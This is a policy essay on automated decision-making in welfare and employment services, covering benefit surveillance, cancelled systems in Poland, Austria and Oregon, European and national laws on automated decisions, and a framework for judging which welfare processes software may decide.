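In the United States, monitoring also reaches people who receive care. A 2016 federal law requires states to verify Medicaid home care visits electronically, and cuts their funding if they don't. Each record must show who gave and received the care, what the service was, where it took place, and when it started and ended. The aim is to stop agencies from billing for visits that never happened.

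The law does not require location tracking, but some states use it. For *Electronic Visit Verification*, Mateescu (2021) interviewed carers and disabled people about the effects. Some felt they had to stay close to home because clocking in at a park or a shop could make a genuine visit look suspicious. Technical faults also delayed carers' wages. Time sheets with occasional spot checks would catch less fraud, but they would not discourage disabled people from leaving home.

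### Whether public money justifies the checks

The American political scientist John Gilliom has argued that this kind of monitoring is wrong for reasons beyond its errors. For *Overseers of the Poor* (2001), he interviewed about fifty mothers on welfare in rural Ohio, where a computer system compared their claims with other records. They talked about hassle, humiliation and the difficulty of feeding their children on what the rules allowed, but seldom about a right to privacy. Some quietly broke the rules, for example by not reporting small earnings from babysitting. Gilliom concluded that an abstract right to privacy does not capture what surveillance does to people whose lives depend on the agency watching them.

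In *The Poverty of Privacy Rights* (2017), the legal scholar Khiara Bridges argues that poor mothers effectively have no privacy rights. She describes pregnant women in New York who had to answer questions about their relationships, diet, drug use and mental health to get care through Medicaid. A woman with private insurance could avoid such questions. In her view, American law treats poverty as a sign of bad character, so officials assume that poor mothers will misuse their privacy.

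Because claimants are asking for public money, the state can reasonably check whatever determines their payment. An agency cannot enforce a savings limit without knowing what claimants have saved, and honest claimants also lose if fraud weakens support for the programme. This does not justify asking a pregnant woman about her relationships or passing her address to immigration officers. Her consent means little if refusing would leave her without a doctor. The mothers in Gilliom's study are a harder case, because the agency had a legitimate reason to ask about their babysitting money and they had an understandable reason to hide it. A higher earnings allowance would have helped both sides more than better surveillance or stronger privacy rights.

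Farmers who receive subsidies and homeowners who deduct mortgage interest also get public money, but they face far fewer questions. Critics also compare benefit fraud with tax evasion. Vervloesem puts Dutch welfare fraud at about €150 million a year and tax fraud at €22 billion, nearly 150 times as much. The welfare figure is probably too low, because Dutch agencies detected more than €744 million in fraudulent claims between 2013 and 2018, or about €124 million a year, and they are unlikely to have found over four fifths of all the fraud. But even if the true amount were ten times the estimate, tax fraud would still be almost 15 times as large.

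Tax authorities do monitor people, using reports of wages from employers and interest from banks, and this works. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people fail to report about 1 percent of wages, which employers both report and tax at source, but about 55 percent of income that nobody else reports, such as some business earnings. This supports DWP's bank checks as a method, but it also means that ordinary employees are watched more closely than many business owners. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed that banks report the yearly total flowing in and out of most accounts, so that the tax authority could find hidden income. Congress dropped the idea after an outcry. Eubanks suggested asking whether the public would accept a tool if it were used on people who were not poor, and the outcry was a fairly clear sign that Americans would not accept this one.

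This suggests that a government confident in bank checks should be willing to use them on taxpayers too, or explain why claimants deserve less privacy. It does not make checking claimants' savings wrong.

### Who stops claiming

Monitoring that deters people from claiming will deter some who were cheating and some who were eligible, and it is hard to tell the two groups apart. Ratcliffe, McKernan and Finegold (2008), in *Effects of Food Stamp and TANF Policies on Food Stamp Receipt*, found that fewer people received food stamps where states used biometric checks such as fingerprinting. The checks may have stopped some people from claiming twice, but may also have put off honest applicants who did not want to be treated like suspects.

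The best evidence comes from immigration enforcement. Between 2008 and 2014, the Secure Communities programme sent the fingerprints of people arrested by local police to immigration authorities. In *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018), Alsan and Yang compared places that joined at different times and found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to claim food stamps or sign up for health insurance. Citizens cannot be deported, so the decline was not caused by unlawful immigrants leaving the rolls. It was largest in households with a non-citizen and in areas where people had most reason to fear deportation.

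Sharing Medicaid data may well frighten away more eligible people, including children who are citizens, than Secure Communities did, because Secure Communities did not use benefit records and Medicaid data could give immigration officers a family's address directly. Bank checks probably deter fewer, since a claimant with £300 in the bank has little to fear from a check for savings of £16,000. DWP could measure the effect during its test period by comparing claimants at the first few banks with similar claimants at other banks, and checking whether those who stopped claiming had still been eligible.

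## What happened after systems were withdrawn

Withdrawing an automated system helps claimants only if they do better under whatever replaces it. An agency might choose cases at random, use a simpler score, keep much the same tool under another name, or go back to having officials assess each person. There is far more evidence about why governments stopped using these systems than about what happened to claimants afterwards.

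### Sixty-one cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, identified 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. During 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners for examples, and searched news reports and government documents. They studied 12 of the cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

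More than half of the 61 cases were in policing and law, and many of these were decisions to stop using facial recognition. Twelve concerned welfare, mostly fraud detection, and five concerned child protection. Eighteen cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Of the other 43 systems, 31 were already in use when the government stopped them, so testing had usually not caught the problem in time.

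Most cancellations had more than one cause. These were the most common:

| Reason for cancellation | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

The governments themselves more often doubted whether a system worked than whether it was fair. This is evidence that agencies buy tools that disappoint them, but it doesn't show that many governments have accepted the argument that people should not be scored at all.

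The counts also depend on how the researchers found their cases. Systems that agencies dropped quietly were less likely to appear in the news, so the study probably overstates how often journalists and campaigners were involved. Few governments publish a register of their systems, so nobody can say what share are cancelled. Redden and colleagues collected what they could about each system's effects and what might come next, but did not compare how claimants fared before and after the system was withdrawn.

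### Poland's three profiles

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles. An adviser asked a standard set of questions about how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work. Each answer received a score from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, and the software assigned a profile based on the total.

The profile determined what help the job centre could offer. People in profile I, who seemed able to find work themselves, mostly got job offers. People in profile II could get almost every kind of help. People in profile III, who had the poorest prospects, could get only a short list of special programmes, some of which barely existed because local authorities weren't interested in running them. In *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, a study of the scheme and its abolition, Flaszyńska (2020) reports that referrals to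 traineeships made up 9.9 percent of the help given in profile II and 0.8 percent in profile III.

Estimates of how many people this affected differ. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, estimates that 33 percent of unemployed people were in profile III, while Flaszyńska estimates that an average of 80 percent were in profile II, which leaves at most a fifth for profiles I and III combined. Some people who had registered only to get health insurance wanted to be in profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them. They could choose their answers to get that result because the questionnaire had leaked onto the internet.

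Poland's human rights ombudsman challenged the scheme, and in June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled unanimously that the provision letting a minister set the profiling rules by regulation was unconstitutional. The judgment, published in English as *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), held that rules about collecting people's personal information belonged in an act of parliament. The judges rejected the ombudsman's other main complaint, that people needed a separate way to appeal against their profile. They did not rule on whether the profiles were accurate, and they delayed the effect of the judgment for a year, so the government could have tried to put the same rules into an act.

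Poland abolished profiling instead. The government's explanation to parliament, the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, also cites a 2016 survey of 327 job centres. About 45 percent said profiling did not help them direct support better, and another 21 percent found it hard to say, so perhaps a third thought it did help. More than half said the fixed lists of support for each profile could stop them from helping people effectively. Officially, advisers had always made the final decision about a person's profile, but they could then offer only the support on that profile's list.

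### What Polish job centres kept

The Sejm's repeal, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o promocji zatrudnienia i instytucjach rynku pracy* (2019), took effect on 14 June 2019. Job centres now had to write each person an individual action plan within 60 days of registration and contact them at least every 60 days. Job centres had used action plans before, but the plans could now include any kind of help the law allowed. The decision that mattered most to unemployed people, which help they could get, was again based on individual assessment.

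However, the ministry kept the questionnaire. It removed the labels that referred to profiling, added questions about what help the person wanted, and made the tool optional. Flaszyńska reports that the ministry left the formula for the two scales unchanged to keep the measurements reliable. A low score no longer legally barred anyone from a traineeship, but an adviser could still calculate the score and be influenced by it.

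The government also had a financial reason to keep something that resembled profiling. The European Union was planning to make some funding conditional on "profiling" jobseekers and assessing their needs. The Sejm document notes that the draft EU rules did not define "profiling", and suggests that the new action plans could satisfy the condition.

Before the repeal, anyone who refused to be profiled lost their status as unemployed for 120 days the first time and up to 270 days for repeated refusals. People still serving one of these exclusions when the scheme ended had to wait until it ran out.

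In January 2020 Flaszyńska asked all 340 job centres about the abolition, and 317 replied. Their views are useful evidence of how the change affected advisers' work, but not of whether people who would have been in profile III found jobs sooner. A later comparison would be difficult because the pandemic reached Poland's labour market within a year of the repeal.

### Austria's employment algorithm

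Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to predict each jobseeker's chance of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes how the model sorted people into groups with good, mediocre and poor prospects. A person had good prospects if the model gave them more than a 66 percent chance of working for at least 90 days in the next seven months. They had poor prospects if it gave them less than a 25 percent chance of working for at least 180 days in the next two years. The AMS meant to spend most on the middle group, give less help to people with good prospects, and send people with poor prospects to outside organisations. Advisers could overrule the model.

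The AMS piloted the algorithm briefly in autumn 2018 but never put it into live use, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). It was due to start nationwide in early 2021, but the data protection authority banned the system in August 2020 because it saw no legal basis for the profiling and thought the system would in effect make automated decisions about individuals.

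The AMS won in the Federal Administrative Court that December. A higher court overturned that ruling and ordered a new review, and on 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) explains that the judges relied on advisers' full authority to depart from the algorithm. The judges did not have to find out how often advisers would have used that authority, although earlier research on officials gives reason to doubt that the power to overrule software always protects people.

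The tool no longer exists, although Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting its "continued use". VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the 2020 ban forced the AMS to delete all its work on the project, which had cost about €2.5 million. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said he would not revive it and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression formulas. Austria has therefore given up this model for good, but it could still use another to predict people's job prospects.

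The algorithm had never gone live, so advisers presumably kept allocating help as they had before. Austria is therefore a poor test of replacing such a system, because it had no period of automated decisions to compare with what came next.

### How well the Austrian model predicted

Researchers could still test the formula, because the AMS had published a simplified version of it. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the version for young adults and applied it to jobseekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. Their main test used about 200 of the 678 people in their data, or 30 percent.

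The model was right about 67 percent of these young people. Only about a third of them found work by the AMS's definition, so a rule that predicted that nobody would find work, and therefore offered everyone support, would have been right about as often.

About 33 of every 100 people found work. The model would have put about ten of the 100 in the group with good prospects, but only five of those ten found work. The other five would have got less help although they needed it. The model would also have left 28 of the 33 who found work out of that group, so the AMS would have saved little money on them.

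The errors fell mainly on women. Critics had attacked the main published model for giving women lower scores. The version for young adults gave women without children higher scores, which could also harm them, because people with good prospects got less support. Among people who did not find work, the share this version wrongly rated as having good prospects was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. But the test was small, and the model made this mistake with only nine or ten people in total, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

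Achterhold and colleagues then tried to repair the model by adjusting its predictions separately for men and women. The gap fell from 19 points to 4, but the share of jobseekers without work whom the model wrongly rated as having good prospects rose from 7 to 11 percent. They consider the loss of performance tolerable, but I think it is a bad trade for a model that already achieved so little.

The study supports the decision not to use this model on young people in Vienna. It does not show that advisers were better, because nobody recorded which of these jobseekers the advisers expected to find work. Some jobseekers may have found jobs because an adviser helped them, which would make the model look worse than it was at identifying who could find work without help. The researchers had no access to the full system, and they did not test the model on older people or compare citizens with foreigners.

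### Oregon's child abuse hotline

Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool gave hotline screeners a score for each report of suspected child abuse or neglect. The score estimated the risk that the child would enter foster care or be the subject of another investigation. Screeners decided whether to send an investigator and could disregard the score. Eleven screeners began using the tool in December 2018, according to *Safety Along the Life of a Case*, a brief by the state's Department of Human Services.

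Oregon based its method on Allegheny County's but added a statistical correction for racial bias. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported on the racial gap in Allegheny's scores. The next month Oregon told staff it would stop using its own tool by the end of June. Senator Ron Wyden, who had raised concerns about racial bias with the state, welcomed the decision, according to PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*.

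The department denied that the news coverage had led to the decision. In Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022), its spokesman said the department had chosen a new screening process in 2021 and the score was incompatible with it. The new process, Structured Decision Making, uses information about the particular family, whereas the score came from patterns in the state's child welfare data. The date supports his account, but PBS reports that the state had only recently decided to replace the algorithm completely with the new process, so the criticism may have affected that part of the decision.

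After withdrawing the score, Oregon used Structured Decision Making rather than unaided judgement. This is a standard procedure that many other places use, and it is less automated than the score. Hotline workers made the decisions throughout, so the change affected the information they received rather than who decided.

The department said it wanted its new screening process to improve equity, accuracy and consistency, and that it dropped the score because the score didn't fit with that process. That explanation is not evidence that the score had harmed families or that the new process would protect children better. To find out, the state would have to compare which families investigators visited, and how many children were later injured, under each process.

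### Bias that nobody records

None of these three governments replaced its tool with random selection, which would have prevented both software and officials from choosing people based on prejudice. Random selection would work better for fraud checks than for a child abuse hotline, where ignoring an urgent report could be dangerous.

Where officials make the choices instead, the main objection to withdrawal is that it brings back biases nobody can see. Achterhold and colleagues point out that an algorithm's designers must state its goal explicitly, so people can examine and debate disparities that may have gone unnoticed for years. Amsterdam, for example, discovered its caseworkers' biases only because it was testing a model. Human error can also be serious, as the false accusations by Michigan's staff showed.

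This is a good reason to keep records, but not necessarily to keep the algorithm. An agency can publish how its officials' decisions differ between groups, and give several officials the same file with only the claimant's name or sex changed. Supporters of withdrawal should ask for these measures when they ask for a system to end. Otherwise, an agency may replace a visible bias with one that nobody is measuring.

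### How to compare before and after

A before-and-after study should start while the old system is still running. It would need to measure:

- **What people received.** For a job centre, this means who got training and who was working six months and two years later. For benefits, it means payments, debts and how long people waited.
- **Mistakes in both directions.** Independent experts could decide a random sample of cases from each period again, including claims that nobody flagged, without knowing which period a case came from.
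- **People who gave up.** This means eligible people who never finished an application or renewal.
- **Differences between groups at each step.** In Barcelona's employment agency, men and women did about equally well overall, which hid the gap in shortlists for mid-salary jobs. *Applied and Filtered* also found that people aged 55 and over did not appear in the agency's data at all, although they were 15.6 percent of the city's workforce.
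- **Staff time and cost.** If the new process works only because the agency hired more people, it might also have improved results under the old one.

The study also needs a comparison group, because results can change for reasons other than the withdrawal. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. If the agency had withdrawn its software halfway through that period, it might have credited the withdrawal with an improvement that was already happening.

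Poland ended profiling in every job centre on the same day, so it could not compare centres that had dropped profiling with centres that still used it. Suppose a country instead drops profiling in half of its job centres a year before the rest. The share of people who find work within six months rises from 30 to 36 percent in the centres that dropped it, and from 30 to 34 percent in the others because the economy is growing. Withdrawal then accounts for about two points of the six-point rise.

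Researchers might still be able to use Poland's records for a weaker test, comparing people who scored just above and just below the boundary of profile III before the repeal. If the restrictions made it harder to find work, people just inside profile III should have done noticeably worse than those just outside it, and the difference should have disappeared after June 2019. The leaked questionnaire complicates this comparison because some people near the boundary had chosen their answers to end up on one side of it. Advisers also no longer had to calculate a score after the repeal, so the people who still had scores may not be typical.

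## Which decisions to take away from machines

Poland stopped using software to determine which help an unemployed person could get, but kept the questionnaire the software had relied on. Other agencies could divide the work similarly, for example by letting software calculate a payment but allowing only an official to stop one. Several countries already have laws about which decisions software may make alone.

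### Laws that depend on discretion

Finland has one of the clearest rules, which it added to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023 (Finlex, 2003). An authority may close a case automatically only if nothing in it requires "case-specific consideration", or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The decision must state that software made it. The person must be able to request a correction free of charge, and software may not decide that request. The authority need not offer this if it granted what the person asked for.

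Under the Finnish rule, an official could decide that illness was a good reason for missing an appointment and leave the software to work out the payment, but the official would have to consider every open question. The rule would have forbidden what happened in Australia, where officials ruled on jobseekers' excuses and the software then cancelled payments without anyone considering whether cancellation was appropriate.

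Finland's transport agency, Traficom, does not use learning AI for its automated decisions. At PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, software also drafts decisions that an officer verifies and finalises, but the rule does not cover these because the Act does not count them as automated. An officer who had to approve 200 such drafts in a working day would have just over two minutes for each.

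Germany's rule on fully automated decisions is strict for government in general and looser for benefits. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain that the general law allows full automation only where another law authorises it and the authority has "neither discretionary power nor a margin of appreciation". A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether the facts meet a vague legal standard. The social code instead allows full automation if there is "no reason for the individual case to be handled by public officials". This rule doesn't mention discretion, but the agency must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the software would miss.

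The social code also requires the agency to hear a claimant before it interferes with their rights. But *SGB X*, as published by the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), lets an agency skip the hearing when it issues many similar decisions or adjusts an income-related benefit to new circumstances. These are the decisions agencies are most likely to automate. A claimant whose employer reported the wrong wage might therefore learn of a benefit cut only when it takes effect.

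It can be hard to tell whether a decision involves discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a law that refers to a "prevailing public interest". In theory such a phrase can lead to one correct answer, but no simple program could find it. Conversely, an agency's guidelines on using discretion may be so precise that officials have nothing left to weigh.

In 2026 Austria put out for comment a bill that would allow some written decisions to be fully automated. Current law requires a person to approve each one. The Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the notes to the draft, argue that discretion need not rule out full automation, because an authority can sometimes set guidelines in advance for how it will use that discretion. Under the bill, people could refuse automation at the start of a case. They could also object afterwards, which would cancel the decision and require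 an official to make a new one.

Deciding in advance works much better for granting requests than for refusing them. Suppose the guidelines for missed appointments accept any hospital stay as an excuse. Software could safely excuse everyone with a hospital record. But if it also refused everyone without one, it would penalise a man who had stayed at home with a sick child, and nobody would have considered his reason.

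### Self-learning algorithms and merit staff

France's Constitutional Council set a different limit in June 2018, ruling that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The Council reasoned that officials must be able to explain in detail to the person affected how the algorithm treated their case.

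The ruling covers less than it seems to. Developers train most risk scores on past cases and then leave them unchanged until the next retraining, so an agency that approves each new version can argue that it kept control. The French family benefits agency can also argue that its score only helps choose which claims officials check.

American law requires states to use staff hired under a merit system to certify households for SNAP. Merit systems were designed to choose civil servants for their qualifications and protect them from political pressure, not to keep out software. An employee who accepts whatever the screen shows, without phoning the applicant about a missing payslip, still satisfies the staffing rule.

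### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main data protection law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing or cutting a benefit has legal effects. But a national parliament can pass a law authorising much of what the article would otherwise forbid, provided the law also protects people's rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The list would still include decisions that a law authorises.

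The word "solely" seemed to give agencies an easy way to avoid the article by having an official approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness, and a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

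In an EU country, Article 22 might therefore still apply even if an agency's staff stopped the payments, as Britain's HMRC pointed out its staff had done with Child Benefit. A court could ask how much the staff relied on the data match.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a critic who thinks people's protection is less certain when it depends on how much a score influenced an official, because that is harder to prove than whether an official took part. If officials follow a score in 990 of 1,000 cases, they may be deferring to it, or the other evidence may usually support the same decision. An agency could find out by hiding the score from officials in a random sample of cases. If officials cut 30 percent of flagged claims when they see the flag but only 12 percent when they don't, the flag is causing many of the cuts.

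The court added in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It is less clear whether Article 22 covers a score that only selects someone for a check. That depends on whether the check itself significantly affects the person. A home visit might, but a five-minute look at a file probably would not.

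### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring. This means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to harmful treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. An agency could break this ban if it used AI to rate claimants partly on their parking fines and cut benefits for those with low ratings. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that predicts household fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality. A score that uses benefit records to find errors in benefits probably would not break the ban.

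Most AI that decides benefits remains legal but counts as high-risk. This category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. Developers will have to manage risks, check their data and keep technical records. Agencies will have to assign trained people to oversee the systems and assess their effect on fundamental rights. It is debatable whether a score that only selects claims for review belongs in this category.

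The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules, but gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems they already had in use. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the start date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits.

The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would probably have excluded Robodebt's averaging and much of the Michigan system that accused people of fraud.

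Austria's bill shows how national legislation can leave it unclear whether European rules apply. Klagsverband (2026), an Austrian anti-discrimination organisation, complained that the draft did not make clear whether its fully automated decisions could involve high-risk AI. If they could, the organisation wanted the bill itself to ensure that authorities follow the AI Act's extra requirements.

### Five questions to ask about a process

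Most of these laws depend on one or two features of a decision. The documented cases suggest that an agency should ask five questions before it automates a process:

1. Does the law call for discretion?
2. Is the result adverse?
3. Can the claimant disprove it with evidence they hold?
4. Can the agency reverse an error before it does harm?
5. Does the decision depend on the person's own facts or on a pattern in a group?

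Discretion matters because software can apply a rule consistently only if there is a rule to apply. In a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Edward Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher compare simple automated decisions to using a calculator. They consider automating discretionary decisions more dangerous because these have no single right answer. Their example is Australia's disability bill, which would let software decide what support a person needs.

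Even an approval can turn out to be adverse to the claimant. If software wrongly approves a family for $188 a month and the agency notices after ten months, the family may owe $1,880. Automatic approval is therefore safe for the claimant only if the agency bears the cost of its own mistakes. German law partly provides for this by requiring an agency to weigh the claimant's reliance on the decision against the public interest before it withdraws a wrongly granted benefit. Reclaiming money in Germany can therefore require judgement even when the arithmetic is simple.

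To disprove a result, a claimant has to know which fact is in dispute and have evidence that settles it. A claimant can use a recent payslip to show that an employer reported the wrong wage, but has no such document to show that a risk score of 0.73 should have been 0.4. Claimants may also have lost the evidence, as many Australians had by the time the government asked them, under Robodebt, about jobs they had left years before. The agency should get the evidence itself if it can do so more easily than the claimant. German law requires benefit agencies to investigate the facts themselves, including those that help the claimant.

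An appeal can't reverse an error in time if the rent is due before the hearing. Appeals also help few people. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social services, reports that an outside tribunal corrected only 0.05 percent of robodebts. Under Finland's general procedure, an authority normally can't enforce a decision until the time for requesting a correction has passed, which protects people who have not yet opened the decision letter. Fraud findings are especially hard to reverse because, as Gilman notes, an accusation can stay in digital records for life.

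The last question separates facts about a claimant, such as their bank balance, from predictions based on people like them. *The Automated Welfare State* cites the scholar Paul Henman, who thinks the risks of AI are lowest when it recognises patterns, higher when it sorts people into categories, and highest when it makes predictions. But decisions based on a claimant's own data can still be wrong. Robodebt used each person's own annual income but produced false debts because it estimated when they had earned it.

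### Eight welfare processes

The answers in the table describe typical schemes, and a country's law can change them.

| Process | Discretion? | Adverse? | Can the claimant disprove it? | Reversible before harm? | Own facts or group pattern? | What the answers favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit calculation | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually, with payslips or bills | If the old amount continues during a dispute | Own facts | Automate, with an official for disputes |
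| Automatic enrolment | Rarely | No, unless a debt follows | Usually | Usually | Own facts | Automate |
| Renewal | Rarely | Only if the agency refuses | Usually, if told which record is wrong | If payments continue | Own facts | Automate approvals only |
| Selection for checks | Agency chooses its method | Not directly | The suspicion, but not the score | If payments continue | Group pattern, if scored | Conflicting |
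| Suspension | Often | Yes | Often, but too late | Rarely | Usually own facts | Official decides first |
| Debt raising | Often, over fault or hardship | Yes | Harder for old debts | If collection waits | Own facts, if the records are detailed enough | Software calculates, official decides |
| Fraud findings | Yes, to judge intent | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Must be own facts | Official decides |
| Care assessment | Yes, for unusual needs | Often | Only the recorded answers | No, missed care is lost | Own answers, weighted by a general formula | Software suggests, official decides |

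One bad answer can outweigh four good ones, so an agency should not just count them. Suppose software stops a payment because a bank reports savings over the limit. Applying the limit requires no discretion, the balance is the claimant's own, and a letter from the bank would prove a mistake. But if the payment stops today and the letter takes three weeks, the claimant misses the rent. If the agency keeps paying for a month while it asks about the savings, a mistake does much less damage.

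An agency may need to split some processes, such as benefit renewal, between software and officials. Software can renew a benefit when the records plainly support it. If the records conflict or the family doesn't reply, the software should pass the case to an official, and the agency should keep paying until the official decides.

A ban on automated suspension needs an exception for new claims that appear to use a stolen identity, because software may have to hold them until an official has checked them. An agency with too few officials to check these claims within days could pay a small advance when the evidence of theft is weak.

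### Where the three camps agree

People who want to expand, repair or withdraw automation could agree on several rows of the table. Few of them object to software that multiplies a correct wage by the right percentage, or that enrols a child for free meals using a record the school already holds. Austria's bill, for instance, cites a family allowance that parents can get without applying. The digital rights group epicenter.works criticises the same bill in its open letter *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, but accepts that full automation can make sense for clearly defined, low-risk procedures that follow fixed rules. It objects that the bill does not sufficiently distinguish these from language models.

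Both sides should also be able to agree that people should make fraud findings. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wants more AI to find errors but insists that staff will make the decisions, which is close to what Gilman and De Liban want for claimants. The two sides would still disagree about how carefully an official must review a case before signing the finding.

They disagree more about ordinary reductions. Suppose 500,000 claimants' benefits fall each month because their wages rose. A strict ban on automated adverse decisions would require an official to review each reduction. At five minutes each, that would take about 42,000 hours a month, or nearly 280 full-time staff, most of whom would be confirming correct sums. Claimants would probably be better off if software made the change, showed them the wage it used, and restored the old amount while an official looked into any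 dispute. A supporter of withdrawal could accept this if claimants really could get the money restored within a day or two.

People disagree about how far a clinician assessing care needs should be allowed to depart from the formula. If the formula suggests 24 hours of care and the clinician has to give a reason for choosing 30, the government still gets a common starting point. Someone who thinks the formula was built to save money would object even to that, because it could lead the clinician to choose a lower figure.

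Supporters of withdrawal and supporters of repair disagree most about using risk scores to choose whom to check. Of the bans that supporters of withdrawal propose, only a ban on risk scores would forbid this when everyone flagged keeps their money. Supporters of repair would ask whether the score worked better than random selection and whether its mistakes fell mainly on one group.

### A letter triggered by a risk score

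Suppose a benefits agency has 200,000 claimants, and 4 percent of them forgot to report a change of income. The agency uses a risk score to pick 10,000 people and sends them a friendly letter asking them to check their details. They don't have to reply, and no payments are stopped.

The letter does well on four of the five questions. It involves no decision that requires discretion, and it doesn't refuse or cut anything. Someone whose details are correct can ignore it, so there is little to disprove or reverse. But the agency chose the letter's recipients because they resembled other people who had made mistakes.

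If the agency sent the 10,000 letters at random, about 400 would reach people with an unreported change. If it used the score to choose recipients and 10 percent of them had an unreported change, 1,000 letters would reach such people. If half of the recipients with an unreported change then corrected their details, 500 people would avoid a growing debt with the score, compared with about 200 under random selection. The agency would also send fewer letters to people whose claims were correct, 9,000 instead of about 9,600.

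Now suppose the letter frightens 1 percent of recipients with correct claims into giving up their benefit. Letters sent at random would lead 96 people to give up their benefit, and letters sent by score would lead 90 to do so. But suppose also that lone parents are 20 percent of claimants and receive half of the letters sent by score, with the same rate of errors as everyone else who gets one. About 45 lone parents would then give up benefits they were entitled to, compared with 19 under random selection, even though scoring would harm slightly fewer people overall.

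The agency could instead send the letter to all 200,000 claimants. If it is as harmless as the agency believes, an online message would cost little and single nobody out. But if it frightens away even 1 percent of those with correct claims, that is 1,920 people. The agency should therefore test the wording on a small random group before deciding whether it needs a score. If the letter proves harmless, the remaining argument for the score is that people ignore messages that everyone gets.

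One more sentence in the letter could change the answers. If it warned that payments would stop unless the claimant replied within ten days, and a fifth of the people with correct claims missed the deadline, 1,800 people would lose their payments. The score would be the same, but the letter would start an automatic suspension. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system also began by asking people for information, so an agency has to ask the five questions about everything that can follow from a letter, including what happens if the claimant doesn't reply.

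The objection to group patterns is weaker when the letter offers something useful. *The Automated Welfare State* notes that in employment services, a high-risk label can lead to training or to compulsory activities backed by penalties. It cites a study of a Flemish tool in which jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times as likely as others to be wrongly labelled high-risk. That mistake would mostly waste some of the training budget if the label led only to an offer of training, but it would punish people for where they were born if the label led to compulsory activities.

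Even a helpful letter can cause trouble later if the agency keeps the score. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that in SyRI, a risk notification meant that a person was considered worth investigating. An official who opens a claimant's file a year later and sees an old high score may draw the same conclusion. To keep the letter low-stakes, the agency would have to delete the individual scores after sending the letters, or at least hide them from anyone who decides claims.
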